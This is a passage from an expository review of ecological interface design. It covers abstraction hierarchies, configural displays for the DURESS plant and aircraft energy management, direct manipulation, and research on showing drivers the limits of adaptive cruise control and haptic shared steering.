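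To help operators reason from knowledge, the display should present the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy, so that they don't have to keep it all in their heads. These principles can conflict. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) acknowledge that the display that best exploits perception may not be the best for solving problems. In that case they would favour problem solving, since operators need the most help when something unfamiliar has happened.

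The DURESS display shows operators all the levels of abstraction, but they can act only on the components. They can see that reservoir 1 is losing energy, but they can't give a single command to hold its energy steady. That would take an automatic controller that could turn the command into settings for several valves and heaters without disturbing anything else. Vicente and Rasmussen thought this would be difficult because so many functions share the same components.

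### Where the automation belongs

Most real plants have automatic controllers, and it isn't obvious where they belong in the analysis. According to *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis* (Amelink, 2010), Vicente's definition of the work domain leaves out both the operator and all automation. The advantage is that the description holds whoever or whatever is in control. But for the automated water tank, such a hierarchy would include the flows, the level and the inlet valve, and omit the controller's target level and its mode (automatic or manual). An operator who closes the valve by hand and sees it reopen needs to know both the target level and the mode.

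Amelink's solution is to put some automation inside the work domain. To the designer of a cruise control, for example, computer-controlled fuel injection is part of the engine. New automation stays outside the domain, like the human operator, and both have to work within its constraints. Amelink illustrates the benefit with Herbert Simon's example of an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path looks complicated, but most of the complexity is in the sand, and an observer who can see the sand can make sense of the path without knowing how the ant works. Similarly, operators might be able to follow what automation is doing if they can see the constraints it works within.

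Amelink acknowledges that this assumes the automation is working properly. It also requires the operator to know the automation's goal. A better picture of the mountains would have helped the Air Inter crew, but they also needed to notice which command the autopilot was following.

Automation also comes in layers. For a system that controls several small drones from a laptop, Amelink drew a separate hierarchy for each layer, from keeping an aircraft in the air to running joint missions. Van Paassen and colleagues prefer to sort the layers by time span, because automation doesn't always take over the lowest layers first. A satellite navigation device, for example, chooses the turns while the driver still steers and picks the destination. They suggest that as automation takes over the inner layers, the operator has less need to see them on the display. That seems right as long as the automation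 is well within its limits. The China Airlines crew's autopilot was close to its limit, so they needed to see the layer it was handling.

Another option is to give the automation a hierarchy of its own. Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007), in *On the Representation of Automation Using a Work Domain Analysis*, did this for an automatic camera, treating the camera and its automated components as separate systems. They compared the result with a more common analysis, which records whether the user or the camera carries out each step of a task. The step-by-step analysis showed how the actions of user and camera fit together. The hierarchy showed what each automated part was for and which components it used, and they argue that users need this information too. They compared only the analyses, so the study doesn't show that a display based on the hierarchy would help a photographer.

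Jamieson and Vicente (2005), in *Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces*, use control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with how controllers keep systems on target. They treat the human, the automation and the plant as distinct, and find that displays for automation in some nuclear plants blur distinctions that control theory requires. In the water tank, for instance, a controller compares the target level with the measured level and sends a command to the inlet valve, which may not move as commanded. The target, the measurement, the command and the valve's actual position are four different things. At Three Mile Island, a panel light went out when a relief valve received the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the unlit light to mean that it was shut.

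The control-theory approach seems to fit the air accidents best. On China Airlines 006, the controller's commands were reaching their limit. On Air Inter 148, the target was wrong. On the 737 MAX, a second controller worked against the pilots by moving the same part of the tail as they did. A hierarchy for the automation would also show why the controller is there, which a diagram of the control loop leaves out.

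### Laws and intentions

DURESS is a *law-driven* work domain, meaning that physical laws largely determine how its variables relate. In an *intent-driven* domain, people's purposes, rules and agreements largely determine these relationships. A public library is an example, since what counts as a good result depends on what the reader wants. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) mention that users very much liked a library search system built on ideas similar to their own, but call this evidence anecdotal and leave open whether the method works beyond process control.

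Many domains are governed by both physical laws and human rules. Amelink analysed sailing races, in which conservation of energy matters at the lower levels and the racing rules matter at the higher ones. The tactics open to a crew also depend on how well they handle the boat, so Amelink had to include the crew's performance in the work domain. This departs from the original idea of describing the domain separately from the people in it.

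Intent-driven domains are harder to analyse, partly because no physical law provides a list of variables. Inflow and outflow are enough to explain changes in the volume of water in a reservoir, but nobody can list everything a reader wants from a novel, and no sensor could measure it. A broken pattern is also weaker evidence of a fault. If a tank's level falls while more water is flowing in than out, something is wrong. But a reader who always borrows crime novels and borrows poetry one day may just have wanted a change.

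Software falls in between. *Examining the Interface Design of Tidyverse* (2025) applies the method to ggplot2, a package for drawing charts in the programming language R. The package's work domain is a "grammar of graphics", a set of rules for building charts out of parts. An analyst can read these rules in full instead of guessing at readers' tastes, but its developers could change them in the next version. The paper also says that designers must set the boundary of the work domain before designing the interface, and in software no physical feature such as a pipe or wall marks that boundary.

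### Would two analysts draw the same hierarchy?

Two competent analysts might make different choices and produce different hierarchies for the same system, and therefore different displays. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) partly accept this objection, writing that the choice of levels depends on the observer's knowledge and interests, although some levels may seem natural for a given system. Amelink had to search for a workable interpretation of the levels when analysing an existing flight control system, and reports that the hierarchy became less ambiguous with the experience of building several.

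The objection is more serious because they wrote in 1990 that designers should settle a display's content by analysis and use experiments only to decide its form. This leaves no obvious way to choose between two analyses that disagree. But the 1992 paper describes an experiment that compared a DURESS display showing only the goals and components with one that showed every level. Experiments can evidently test content too, and they seem the better way to settle a disagreement.

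It is unclear how often analysts disagree. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications of ecological interface design since 1992 and found that designers had used the framework in varying ways, but the review covered different projects, not two analysts working independently on the same system. Such comparisons would take a lot of work. Moïse, Thomaidis and Guillemette, in *Systematic Literature Review on Work Domains Represented by the Abstraction Hierarchy*, mention the time and effort that even one hierarchy takes.

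Physics limits how much analysts can disagree in law-driven domains. Two analysts of DURESS might divide up the levels differently, but if one left out the energy balance, the other could show that this was a mistake. Amelink's work offers a modest example of agreement. An analysis of how pilots fly an approach by hand showed the importance of managing the aircraft's total energy, which pilots can trade between height and speed. Engineers had already based an automatic flight control system on the same principle in the 1970s and 1980s, before ecological interface design existed. Two analysts of a library, by contrast, could disagree about its purpose, and they would have to ask the librarians and readers, who might also disagree.

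## How is a relationship between variables turned into a shape people can read?

The abstraction hierarchy gives the designer a list of variables and the equations that connect them. Printing the equations wouldn't help an operator much, so designers arrange simple marks so that together they have a visible property that none of them has alone. Psychologists call this an *emergent feature*, which Stupina (2010), in *Perceptual Organization in Vision*, describes as a feature that materialises from a configuration. Parallelism, for instance, requires at least two lines. In the water tank panel with a bar for inflow and a bar for outflow, the emergent feature is the slope of the line that joins the ends of the bars.

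A *configural display* has emergent features but also leaves the separate values readable. The essay *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* contrasts this with an older choice between *separable* displays, such as a row of gauges, and *integral* ones, which merge several variables into one figure. One of its examples shows doctors a patient's overall cardiovascular risk and how much blood pressure, cholesterol and other measurements each contribute to it. A doctor who saw only the overall risk would not know what to treat.

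### Shapes that mean something

Designers can easily give a graphic a striking emergent feature that means nothing. Suppose a designer draws the tank's inflow as the height of a rectangle and its outflow as the width. People would notice the rectangle's area, which is inflow multiplied by outflow. With 8 units of water flowing in each second and 6 flowing out, the area is 48. With 12 in and 4 out, the area is also 48, but the tank is filling four times as fast. The change in level depends on the difference between the flows, and the only hint of that difference is that the rectangle is taller than it is wide.

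In *Graphical Interfaces to Complex Systems*, Flach and Bennett (1992) argue that it is critical for problem solving that a graphic's geometric constraints reflect the functional constraints of the process, a match called *semantic mapping*. In a longer review, *Graphical Displays*, Bennett and Flach (1992) explain that research on visual attention can't settle a design by itself because it deals with visual features, whereas an operator's task concerns the process behind them. Someone could judge areas very quickly and still learn nothing useful about the tank. In their later book, *Display and Interface Design* (2011), they therefore ask designers to consider the domain together with the human and the interface.

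When physical laws govern a system, the designer can draw the constraints they impose. In *Configural and Pictorial Displays*, Bennett and Flach (2013) usually prefer pictures that build on what users already know, such as familiar icons, when people's intentions matter more than physics, as with a mobile phone. The division isn't strict. One of the ecological displays in the essay, designed for military commanders, includes a graphic of the ratio between the two sides' forces, although no conservation law governs a battle.

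### Water, heat and temperature in one picture

Vicente and Rasmussen drew the water in each DURESS reservoir as a four-sided figure. The length of the top edge shows the inflow, and that of the bottom edge shows the outflow. The left side is vertical, and the right side joins the ends of the two edges. A level inside the figure shows the volume. They compare the figure to a funnel. If the bottom is wider than the top, more water is leaving than arriving, and the level should fall.

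Suppose the inflow is 8 units a second and the outflow is 6. The right side then leans outward by 2 from bottom to top. Dividing this by the height of the figure, which stands for the density of water, gives the rate at which the volume changes. If the density is 1, the rate is

(8 − 6) / 1 = 2 units per second

When the flows match, the right side is vertical.

The energy graphic works the same way, except that its top edge has two parts, a pale one for the heat that arrives with the water and a dark one for the heat from the heater. One unit of energy here is the amount that warms one unit of water by 1 °C. If the reservoir holds 50 units of water at its target of 40 °C, it stores 50 × 40 = 2,000 units of energy. Water arriving at 10 °C brings in 8 × 10 = 80 units a second, and water leaving at 40 °C removes 6 × 40 = 240. If the heater supplies 240 units a second, the top edge is 320 units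 long and the bottom edge 240, so the stored energy is rising by 80 units a second.

Neither graphic alone shows what the temperature will do, because temperature is energy divided by volume. A third graphic, between the other two, does the division with lines:

1. A horizontal line of fixed length sticks out from the current water level, with a ball on its end.
2. A diagonal line always touches the ball, so it gets steeper as the volume rises.
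3. Another line runs across from the current energy level until it meets the diagonal, then turns down to the temperature scale.

A steeper diagonal makes the line land closer to zero on the temperature scale. With 2,000 units of energy, the line lands at 40 °C if there are 50 units of water and at 25 °C if there are 80. In this example, the reservoir will hold 70 units of water and 2,800 units of energy after ten seconds. The temperature will still be 40 °C because the energy line will have risen and the diagonal will have become steeper in proportion.

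The picture can also help an operator correct a mistake. An operator who wants a steady temperature might turn the heater down to 160, so that the energy flows match and the side of the energy graphic is vertical. But the volume is still rising, so the same energy is spreading through more water, and the temperature starts to fall by 1.6 °C a second. The operator would see the diagonal get steeper as the temperature drops. If the operator matches the water flows first, the diagonal stops moving, and the operator can then set the temperature with the heater alone. Vicente and Rasmussen expected people to discover this order more quickly with the graphic than without it.

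### What a leak looks like

Now suppose the reservoir leaks 3 units a second, with everything else as in the first example. The meters on the pipes don't measure the escaping water, so the edges of the water graphic keep their lengths and its side still leans outward, as it should when the reservoir is filling, even though the level is falling.

| | No leak | Leak of 3 units a second |
|---|---|---|
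| Inflow and outflow shown | 8 and 6 | 8 and 6 |
| Change in volume implied by the lean | +2 a second | +2 a second |
| Actual change in volume | +2 a second | −1 a second |
| Volume after ten seconds | 70 | 40 |
| Stored energy after ten seconds | 2,800 | 1,600 |
| Temperature after ten seconds | 40 °C | 40 °C |

The volume should be rising by 2 units a second but is falling by 1, so 3 units a second are unaccounted for. The operator can see that something is wrong and estimate the size of the leak. An operator who watched only the temperature would not notice the leak, because the escaping water takes heat with it in proportion to its volume.

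However, the graphic doesn't make the leak obvious at a glance. In a still picture, the leaning side and the water level both look normal, and the mismatch between them shows only once the level has visibly moved. As with the Steamer water meter, the operator has to compare the current reading with a remembered one. A short trail of recent levels beside the scale would help. The operator also can't tell from this graphic whether the reservoir is leaking or the level sensor is drifting. The energy graphic might not help either, because a real plant would probably calculate the stored energy from the measured level and temperature, so a bad level reading would distort both graphics.

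### Two controls and one store of energy

Pilots face a similar problem with coupled goals. They control height and speed with the throttle and the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down, but each control affects both height and speed. In *Theoretical Foundations for a Total Energy-Based Perspective Flight-Path Display*, Amelink, Mulder and colleagues (2005) used the abstraction hierarchy to look for what connects the two controls to the two goals, and identified it as the aircraft's energy.

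For each unit of the aircraft's weight, the total energy is

h + v² / 2g

where h is height, v is speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second every second. The first term is the energy of height and the second is the energy of motion, and both come out in metres. To a first approximation, the throttle changes the total and the elevator moves energy between the two terms.

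Suppose an aircraft on approach should be at 300 metres and flying at 70 metres a second. Its total energy, expressed as a height, should then be 300 + 250 = 550 metres. If the altimeter shows 330 metres, the aircraft is 30 metres too high, but the right correction depends on its speed. At 65.7 metres a second, its energy is 330 + 220, which is also 550 metres, so the pilot only needs to lower the nose and turn the extra height into speed. At 70 metres a second, it has 30 metres too much energy. Lowering the nose would bring it down to 300 metres at about 74 metres a second, which is too fast, so the pilot also has to reduce thrust.

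Amelink and colleagues added energy information to a "tunnel-in-the-sky" display, which draws the planned route as a tunnel in perspective. The *total energy reference profile* shows how much energy the aircraft should have along the route. If the aircraft's energy matches the profile but its height is wrong, the pilot can correct the error with the elevator. If its energy is off the profile, the pilot needs the throttle. The *energy angle* shows how fast the total energy is changing, expressed as the angle at which the aircraft could climb or descend without changing speed. The aircraft is speeding up when this angle is above its actual flight path and slowing down when it is below. The pilot moves the energy angle with the throttle and the flight path with the elevator.

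The idea came from engineers who had found that automatic control systems were more stable when they used energy as feedback. According to the essay on ecological interfaces, most pilots were very sceptical that the display would help them. The essay doesn't treat this as a problem, because it argues that a display should shape operators' mental models, not just match the ones they already have. That aim is reasonable when the physics is this well understood. But a correct equation doesn't guarantee that a busy pilot will use the new cue, so the pilots' doubts were worth testing.

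### How close together should readings be?

Ecological designers start from the process, whereas the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell started from how people handle information. In *Proximity compatibility principle* (1995), they propose that displays relevant to the same task or mental operation should be close together in perceptual space. Readings can be close by sitting side by side, sharing a colour or forming parts of one object. Conversely, a reading that someone needs on its own should be easy to separate from the rest. In *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (1989), an early application to aircraft stalls, Andre and Wickens looked at the effects of space and colour. How close an aircraft is to stalling depends on its speed, bank angle and other factors, so a pilot has to consider several readings together.

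The two approaches often lead to the same layout. Under either one, a designer would put a reservoir's inflow next to its outflow. But closeness doesn't determine which shape to draw. The rectangle puts inflow and outflow as close together as they can be, in a single object, and still makes their product the most obvious feature. To apply the proximity principle, a designer also has to know beforehand which readings a task combines, whereas Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays that would still work for tasks nobody had listed.

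Researchers tested these ideas by comparing bar graphs with *object displays*, which draw several variables as one closed shape. Wickens and colleagues had found that people combined information better with object displays. In *Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance*, Sanderson, Flach and colleagues could not replicate or generalise that advantage. In two studies, people did better with a bar graph if it had a strong emergent feature that corresponded directly to what they needed to know. For example, the tops of several bars might form a straight line whenever the process is normal.

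Holt, Bennett and Flach (2015), in *Emergent Features and Perceptual Objects*, measured how quickly and accurately people identified a system's state with four displays. A configural graph with coordinate axes did best, followed by a bar graph, then plain letters and numbers. A polar graphic, which draws the data as a single closed shape, came last, making the data harder to use than text did. Two of the three researchers were the main advocates of semantic mapping and had designed the winning display on their own principles, so an independent replication would be valuable.

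In *The Complex Role of Perceptual Organization in Visual Display Design Theory*, Sanderson, Haskell and Flach (1992) predicted that people would detect failures best on a display whose emergent feature matched the task, but they found no difference between three displays. In case participants hadn't worked out what the feature meant, the researchers explained it in a second experiment and advised them on how to use it. Detection speeds now differed, but people were fastest with one of the other displays. The researchers suspected that people had grouped the marks in some other way that overpowered the intended feature. Semantic mapping seems better at explaining why a bad graphic fails than at predicting which of several plausible ones will work best. Designers therefore still need to test the form of a display on people, even if they are confident about its content.

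Combining readings can also make each one harder to see. A reservoir with 3 units a second flowing in and 1 flowing out fills at the same rate as one with 8 flowing in and 6 flowing out. An integral display of the net flow would look the same for both, but if users need 6 units a second, the first reservoir is failing to supply them. The DURESS graphic avoids this problem because its edges show the two flows separately, though an operator who focuses on the leaning side may still pay less attention to the edges. Bennett and Flach reviewed the laboratory research and cautiously concluded that the results don't rule out a display that shows both the relationship and the individual readings well.

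### Acting on the graphic

An operator who has spotted the leak still has to act on it. To hold the level steady, the operator must raise the inflow from 8 to 9 units a second, to match the outflow of 6 plus the leak of 3. If the only way to adjust a valve is to type its name and a number, or to find the right knob in a row of similar ones, a clear graphic narrows the gulf of evaluation but doesn't make the adjustment any easier, so the gulf of execution stays as wide as before.

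The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term *direct manipulation* for interfaces that keep objects visible and let people act on them by moving them or pressing labelled buttons instead of typing commands. Each action is quick, reversible and has an immediate visible effect. To explain why such interfaces feel direct, Hutchins and colleagues split the distance between a user and a system into two parts. *Semantic distance* is the gap between what the user has in mind and what the interface can express. *Articulatory distance* is the gap between the meaning of an expression and its physical form. A table can show how fast a tank is filling, but a moving graphic has a smaller articulatory distance because its form resembles the change it represents. Input can also resemble its meaning, as when someone moves a mouse in the direction they want the cursor to go.

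They add that users must be able to use what the system displays as part of their next command. On many systems in 1985, users could not act on a file by acting on its name in a displayed list. The pointers that operators drag to set the valves in DURESS meet this condition, because they also show the current settings. Clicking on a pump turns it on or off. To counter the leak, the operator can drag the pointer for one of the reservoir's supply valves and watch the top edge of the water graphic lengthen until the level holds.

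Mistakes in a plant, however, are harder to correct than mistakes with files on a screen. Flows in DURESS lag behind the controls, and an operator who heats an empty reservoir can't undo the damage. Hutchins and colleagues accept delays inherent in the domain. The DURESS display makes these delays fairly manageable by showing each valve's setting separately from the flow through it, so the operator can see that a command has gone through before the water responds. Irreversible actions are a bigger problem because much of the appeal of direct manipulation is that people can try something and take it back. The essay on ecological interfaces describes displays on which people can test an idea before committing to it. In a plant, this would require a simulated preview separate from the live controls.

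Some commands are also easier to describe than to perform. Hutchins and colleagues recommend a script for repetitive operations, and point out that direct manipulation handles precise values and whole classes of objects poorly. An operator who wants a flow of exactly 6.25 units would probably prefer to type it, and one who wants to close every valve in a building needs a single command. Direct manipulation doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the plant, either. Even if the interface is so good that people stop noticing it, they still face all the difficulties of the process itself.

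When automation is running, the most obvious thing to drag may be the wrong one. If the operator of the automated water tank dragged the inlet valve shut, the controller would soon reopen it. The operator needs to move the controller's target level instead. A designer could draw the target as a draggable marker on the tank, next to the water level, and lock the valve's pointer until someone switches the controller to manual.

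## How can a driver see or feel the limits of a car's automation?

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set gap to the car ahead, much as the water tank's controller holds the water level. A sensor measures the gap, and the system adjusts the throttle and brakes to maintain it. Like the autopilot on China Airlines 006, it can make only limited corrections. A system modelled on a 2004 Mercedes-Benz, for instance, could use only a third of the car's braking power, which limited its deceleration to 0.28 g, or about 2.7 metres per second every second. When the car ahead brakes much harder than that, the driver has to step in.

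Many drivers don't know the limits of their own systems. NHTSA's *Evaluation of Adaptive Cruise Control Interface Requirements* tested people who owned cars with ACC, and only two of them understood that their system did not detect stopped vehicles. The drivers still coped fairly well, and only one failed to respond when the system gave an alert at its limit.

Decades before adaptive cruise control (ACC) existed, Gibson drew the driver's problem as a "field of safe travel" ahead of the car. In the version that van Paassen and colleagues reproduce, the field contains a shorter zone, the minimum stopping distance. A car with ACC in effect has two minimum stopping distances. If it is closing on another car at 15 metres a second, full braking removes the closing speed within about 14 metres, but the ACC needs 41 metres. Drivers get a feel for the shorter distance by using the brakes, but nothing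 on the road shows them the longer one.

### Drawing the braking limit

Seppelt and Lee (2007), in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*, used ecological interface design to put that limit on a small dashboard screen. The display is a single yellow shape that moves and changes size. Three variables control it:

- Time headway is the gap divided by the driver's own speed. It sets how high the shape sits on the screen, so the shape sinks as the driver follows more closely.
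- Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. Its inverse sets the shape's vertical size, so the shape gets taller as a collision gets nearer.
- Closing speed sets the shape's width.

While the driver is catching up with the car ahead, or matching its speed, the shape is a triangle pointing down, like a yield sign. If the car ahead pulls away, the bottom point widens into an edge and the triangle becomes a trapezoid. A fixed dashed line near the bottom of the screen marks a headway of 1.5 seconds, and a fixed pair higher up marks the 0.28 g braking limit.

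Suppose a driver is travelling 45 metres behind another car at 30 metres a second (108 km/h). The braking needed to avoid contact is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. The table shows what happens if the car ahead suddenly drops to a lower steady speed while the gap is still 45 metres.

| Speed of car ahead | Headway | Closing speed | Time to collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
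| 25 m/s | 1.5 s | 5 m/s | 9 s | 0.03 g |
| 15 m/s | 1.5 s | 15 m/s | 3 s | about 0.25 g |
| 14 m/s | 1.5 s | 16 m/s | 2.8 s | about 0.29 g |

The ACC can barely handle the second case and cannot handle the third. Headway is the same in all three because it depends only on the gap and the driver's own speed, so a headway gauge alone would not distinguish them. On Seppelt and Lee's display, the triangle would be three times as wide and three times as tall in the second case as in the first (ignoring the minimum size that keeps the shape visible).

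The braking needed also equals half the closing speed multiplied by the inverse of the time to collision. Those two quantities are the triangle's width and height, so its area is proportional to the braking needed. The product is meaningful here, unlike the product of inflow and outflow that made a rectangle a bad graphic for the water tank. The limit lines are only approximate, because they are fixed while the limit depends on both dimensions together. Seppelt and Lee treat the limit as reached when the shape crosses the lines in either direction, yet a closing speed of 16 metres a second needs only about 0.15 g of braking if the gap is 90 metres.

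Because width and height grow together, the shape looms much as an approaching car does. Drivers can already see the real car loom through the windscreen, but Seppelt and Lee point out that the change is often gradual and may at first be too small to notice. The display exaggerates this change and also shows how hard this particular automation can brake, which the light from the road can't specify.

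### Traffic and rain

Seppelt and Lee tested the display on 24 drivers in a simulator, comparing a group that had it with a group that did not. Each person made four 20-minute drives, two with ACC available and two without. They could turn the ACC on and off as they liked. The experimenters told them about the 0.28 g limit and pointed out the lines on the display, but did not explain what the lines meant.

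In the traffic drives, the car ahead repeatedly braked too hard for the ACC, at up to 0.91 g for as long as a second. Drivers without the display took longer to brake as these events got more severe. Drivers with the display reacted after about the same delay each time, and usually sooner. They also braked more often and had no collisions, while the other group had five.

Seppelt and Lee report the difference in collisions as statistically significant, but there were only five collisions. Even if the display had no effect and each collision was equally likely to happen in either group, all five would fall in the same group about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker if one driver had more than one collision. The braking results are more convincing because they rest on many more events. Seppelt and Lee also classified 163 driver takeovers from the ACC as safe or unsafe, and the proportions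 did not differ significantly between the groups.

In the rain drives, rain weakened the radar, so the ACC sometimes lost the car ahead and sped up. The display's colour faded from yellow towards grey as the rain got heavier, and the shape froze whenever the sensor failed. Seppelt and Lee detected no benefit from the display. Most drivers had already turned the ACC off, which left only 46 braking responses to analyse. The design was also partly at fault, because the fading made it harder to see that the shape had frozen.

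A constantly moving graphic could take the driver's eyes off the road. During the drives, people also listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In rain, those with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, versus 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate. This suggests that the display made driving less demanding, though response times don't show where people looked. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) recorded glances in a study of a different display, which showed what the ACC was tracking. No glance at any cruise-control display lasted longer than 0.73 seconds. The FHWA recommended more testing in complex traffic.

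### What the display was up against

The experiment's main weakness is its baseline. Drivers in the comparison group had no display, so the results can't show whether the shape helped or whether any continuous information about headway, such as a plain number, would have worked as well. Seppelt and Lee defend this choice by arguing that production cars mostly showed fixed settings, such as the chosen speed and gap, which would not have helped drivers.

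That was probably fair to the cars on sale. More recent production displays don't seem to do much better. Perrier, Louw and Carsten, in *Usability testing of three visual HMIs for assisted driving*, write that manufacturers' designs vary but all communicate the same limited information about ACC. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz. Some saw a simple instrument panel and others a complex one, and half had a short introduction to the panel beforehand. The introduction helped them recognise when the lane-centring system had temporarily stopped working. Neither the introduction nor the choice of panel helped them recognise when the ACC had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Outperforming a poor production display is therefore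 only weak evidence for a theory about how to draw constraints.

The task may also have favoured the display. The experimenters told everyone to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds and paid a bonus of up to $5 for doing it precisely. Seppelt and Lee think this is unlikely to have biased the comparison, since both groups had the same instructions, but only the group with the display had a line marking 1.5 seconds.

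Each 20-minute ACC drive also contained 44 possible failures, far more than anyone would meet on a real road. Seppelt and Lee suggest that this failure rate understates the display's benefit, because people neglect automation that rarely fails and would then need the display more. But a driver who has gone months without a failure might also have stopped looking at the display. A 20-minute drive can't settle this question, in which Nissan, which funded the research, had an obvious interest.

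### Informing or warning

The 2007 paper concludes that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but this went beyond its data because nobody in the experiment received a warning. In *Keeping the driver in the loop*, Seppelt and Lee (2019) tested 48 drivers in a simulator, comparing ACC that gave discrete warnings with ACC that continuously showed its state relative to its limits. Drivers with continuous feedback relied on the ACC more appropriately, understood it better and more often acted before a failure became serious.

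Timing is one reason to expect this. In the last row of the table, a warning that sounds as soon as the needed braking exceeds 0.28 g gives the driver about 4.5 seconds before even full braking would be too late, if the ACC brakes as hard as it can in the meantime. If the car ahead had slowed to 10 metres a second, the driver would have less than two seconds. That may be enough for an alert driver but not for one who first has to work out what the sound means. If the car ahead slowed gradually, a continuous display could show the margin shrinking before the warning sounded, but if it braked suddenly, neither would give much notice.

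Seppelt's dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009), gives trust as another reason for such feedback. Drivers decide whether to use automation partly by how much they trust it, and continuous feedback lets them adjust that trust to the situation. A few bad experiences are a poor substitute, as the 2007 experiment shows. Each spell of rain or traffic got worse and then eased off, and at the same level of reliability, drivers used the ACC less when its reliability was recovering than when it was declining.

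Warnings can still help. Lee and McGehee, in *Effects of Adaptive Cruise Control and Alert Modality on Driver Performance*, found that drivers could take over effectively when a warning told them that the ACC had reached the limit of its braking authority. They tried a visual icon together with sound, seat vibration and brake pulses. Adding cues did not speed up reactions, and combining them slowed braking in severe situations. A car can have both a continuous display, for a driver who is watching the gap, and an alarm, for one who isn't.

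A driver who is looking at the road could also hear the automation's state. The second experiment in Seppelt and Lee's 2019 study compared visual, auditory and combined displays, and the combined display worked best. But *Graded auditory feedback based on headway* (2018) warns that drivers often find such feedback annoying and may stop using the system. *Continuous auditory feedback on the status of adaptive cruise control* describes an attempt to avoid this in trucks by using sounds that blend into the engine and wind noise. The drivers found a sound for lane position somewhat useful, but not the sounds for headway and ACC status, and they generally preferred a quiet cabin.

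### Forces on the wheel and pedal

Drivers already have their hands on the steering wheel, so a designer can use it to communicate without adding anything to look at or listen to. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both push on the same wheel or pedal, and its resulting position controls the car. For steering, the automation calculates the angle at which it would hold the wheel, and a motor pulls the wheel towards that angle as a spring would (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, *Haptic shared control*, 2011). The driver can go along with the pull, ignore it or resist it.

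Suppose the spring pulls with 0.2 newton metres of turning force for every degree of difference. If the automation would steer 10 degrees to the left and the driver holds the wheel straight, the driver feels a pull of 2 newton metres to the left. The direction of the pull shows which way the automation would steer, and its strength shows how far that is from the driver's own steering. Doubling the spring's stiffness doubles the pull. Abbink and colleagues call this stiffness the *level of haptic authority*. At zero stiffness the driver steers alone, and if the stiffness is so high that the driver can't overcome the pull, the car in effect steers itself. Designers who want the driver to have final control must keep the force below what the driver can overcome.

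The stiffness can also change from moment to moment. In one of their lane-keeping systems, the wheel got stiffer as the car neared the edge of the lane, so drivers could feel the situation becoming more critical. Their accelerator pedal for following other cars got stiffer as the car ahead got closer. A stiff pedal can never take over the driving the way a stiff wheel can, because it only makes accelerating harder.

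The rule that the wheel's position must control the car directly helps the driver feel what command the car is getting. Abbink and colleagues contrast it with a "haptic flight director" for aircraft, in which the automation's commands push the stick and the pilot lets them through by holding the stick in the centre. Pilots could feel that the automation was doing something, but they could no longer tell from the stick's position what command the aircraft was getting, which makes it hard to know when and how to disagree with the automation.

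Drivers generally steer better with haptic guidance than without it. In an experiment by Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie that Abbink and colleagues cite, guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the demand on drivers' vision by about 29%. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibration cues for drivers who are busy with something else, cites a test in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2% of cases with haptic shared control and 21.2% with manual control.

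The results depend on what the automation is designed to do. When Griffiths and Gillespie placed obstacles in the middle of the guided path, drivers worked harder and hit more of them with guidance than without it, because the wheel kept pulling them back. A later design from Delft University of Technology dealt with this by making the wheel less stiff around any angle that would steer into the obstacle. In an emergency the stiffness could even become negative, so that the wheel tended to turn away from that angle on its own. The driver still chose whether to go left or right, and the system then helped complete the manoeuvre. With this support, drivers crashed less and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner.

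### When the guidance stops

Drivers may come to rely on a guiding force that is always present. In one simulator experiment, 32 people steered along a curving road at a fixed 100 km/h with several kinds of guidance. Towards the end of each run, the guidance stopped without warning just before a bend. The table shows the drivers' largest deviation from the lane centre, averaged across drivers, in that bend and in an identical earlier one.

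| Guidance | Bend with guidance working | Bend after it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Only when the car was heading more than 0.5 m off centre | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, twice as strong | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

The stronger the continuous guidance, the better people steered while it worked and the worse they steered just after it failed. These *after-effects* were brief, and a car that strayed 0.68 metres in a 3.6-metre lane would normally stay inside the lines. Drivers who had been resisting the wheel's pull strayed further towards the inside of the bend when the guidance failed, so their resistance partly predicted who would have trouble.

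Guidance that switched on only near the edge of the lane avoided after-effects, because drivers steered for themselves most of the time. But most of these drivers couldn't tell that the guidance had stopped working, whereas those with continuous guidance usually noticed. Continuous guidance therefore makes a failure easier to notice but leaves drivers less prepared for it. Drivers also found gentle continuous guidance more satisfying than guidance that switched on and off.

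### Sharing control or taking turns

Most automation on the road relies on *traded control*, in which the driver and the automation take turns. With ACC, for example, the driver leaves the pedals alone until it is time to take over. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is based on a long-running classroom debate. One author argues that haptic shared control can remedy familiar problems of automation, such as losing track of the situation, losing skills through lack of practice and relying on the system too much. Another replies that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer.

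The dispute is partly about what shared control is for. De Winter had earlier called its performance benefits over manual driving meagre. Abbink argues that its purpose is to keep drivers involved so that they catch the automation's mistakes, not to improve steering. By that standard, many of the experiments measured the wrong thing. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that researchers usually compared guidance with manual driving instead of with other automation, and assumed that the automation behind the guidance was perfect. They had little evidence about trust, overreliance or loss of skill over the long term.

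The debaters end by agreeing that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. This seems sensible, because on an empty motorway automation makes few mistakes for a driver to catch, and resting a hand on a moving wheel for hours is tedious. On a busier road, the driver will more often want to steer differently from the automation, and can do so sooner if already steering.

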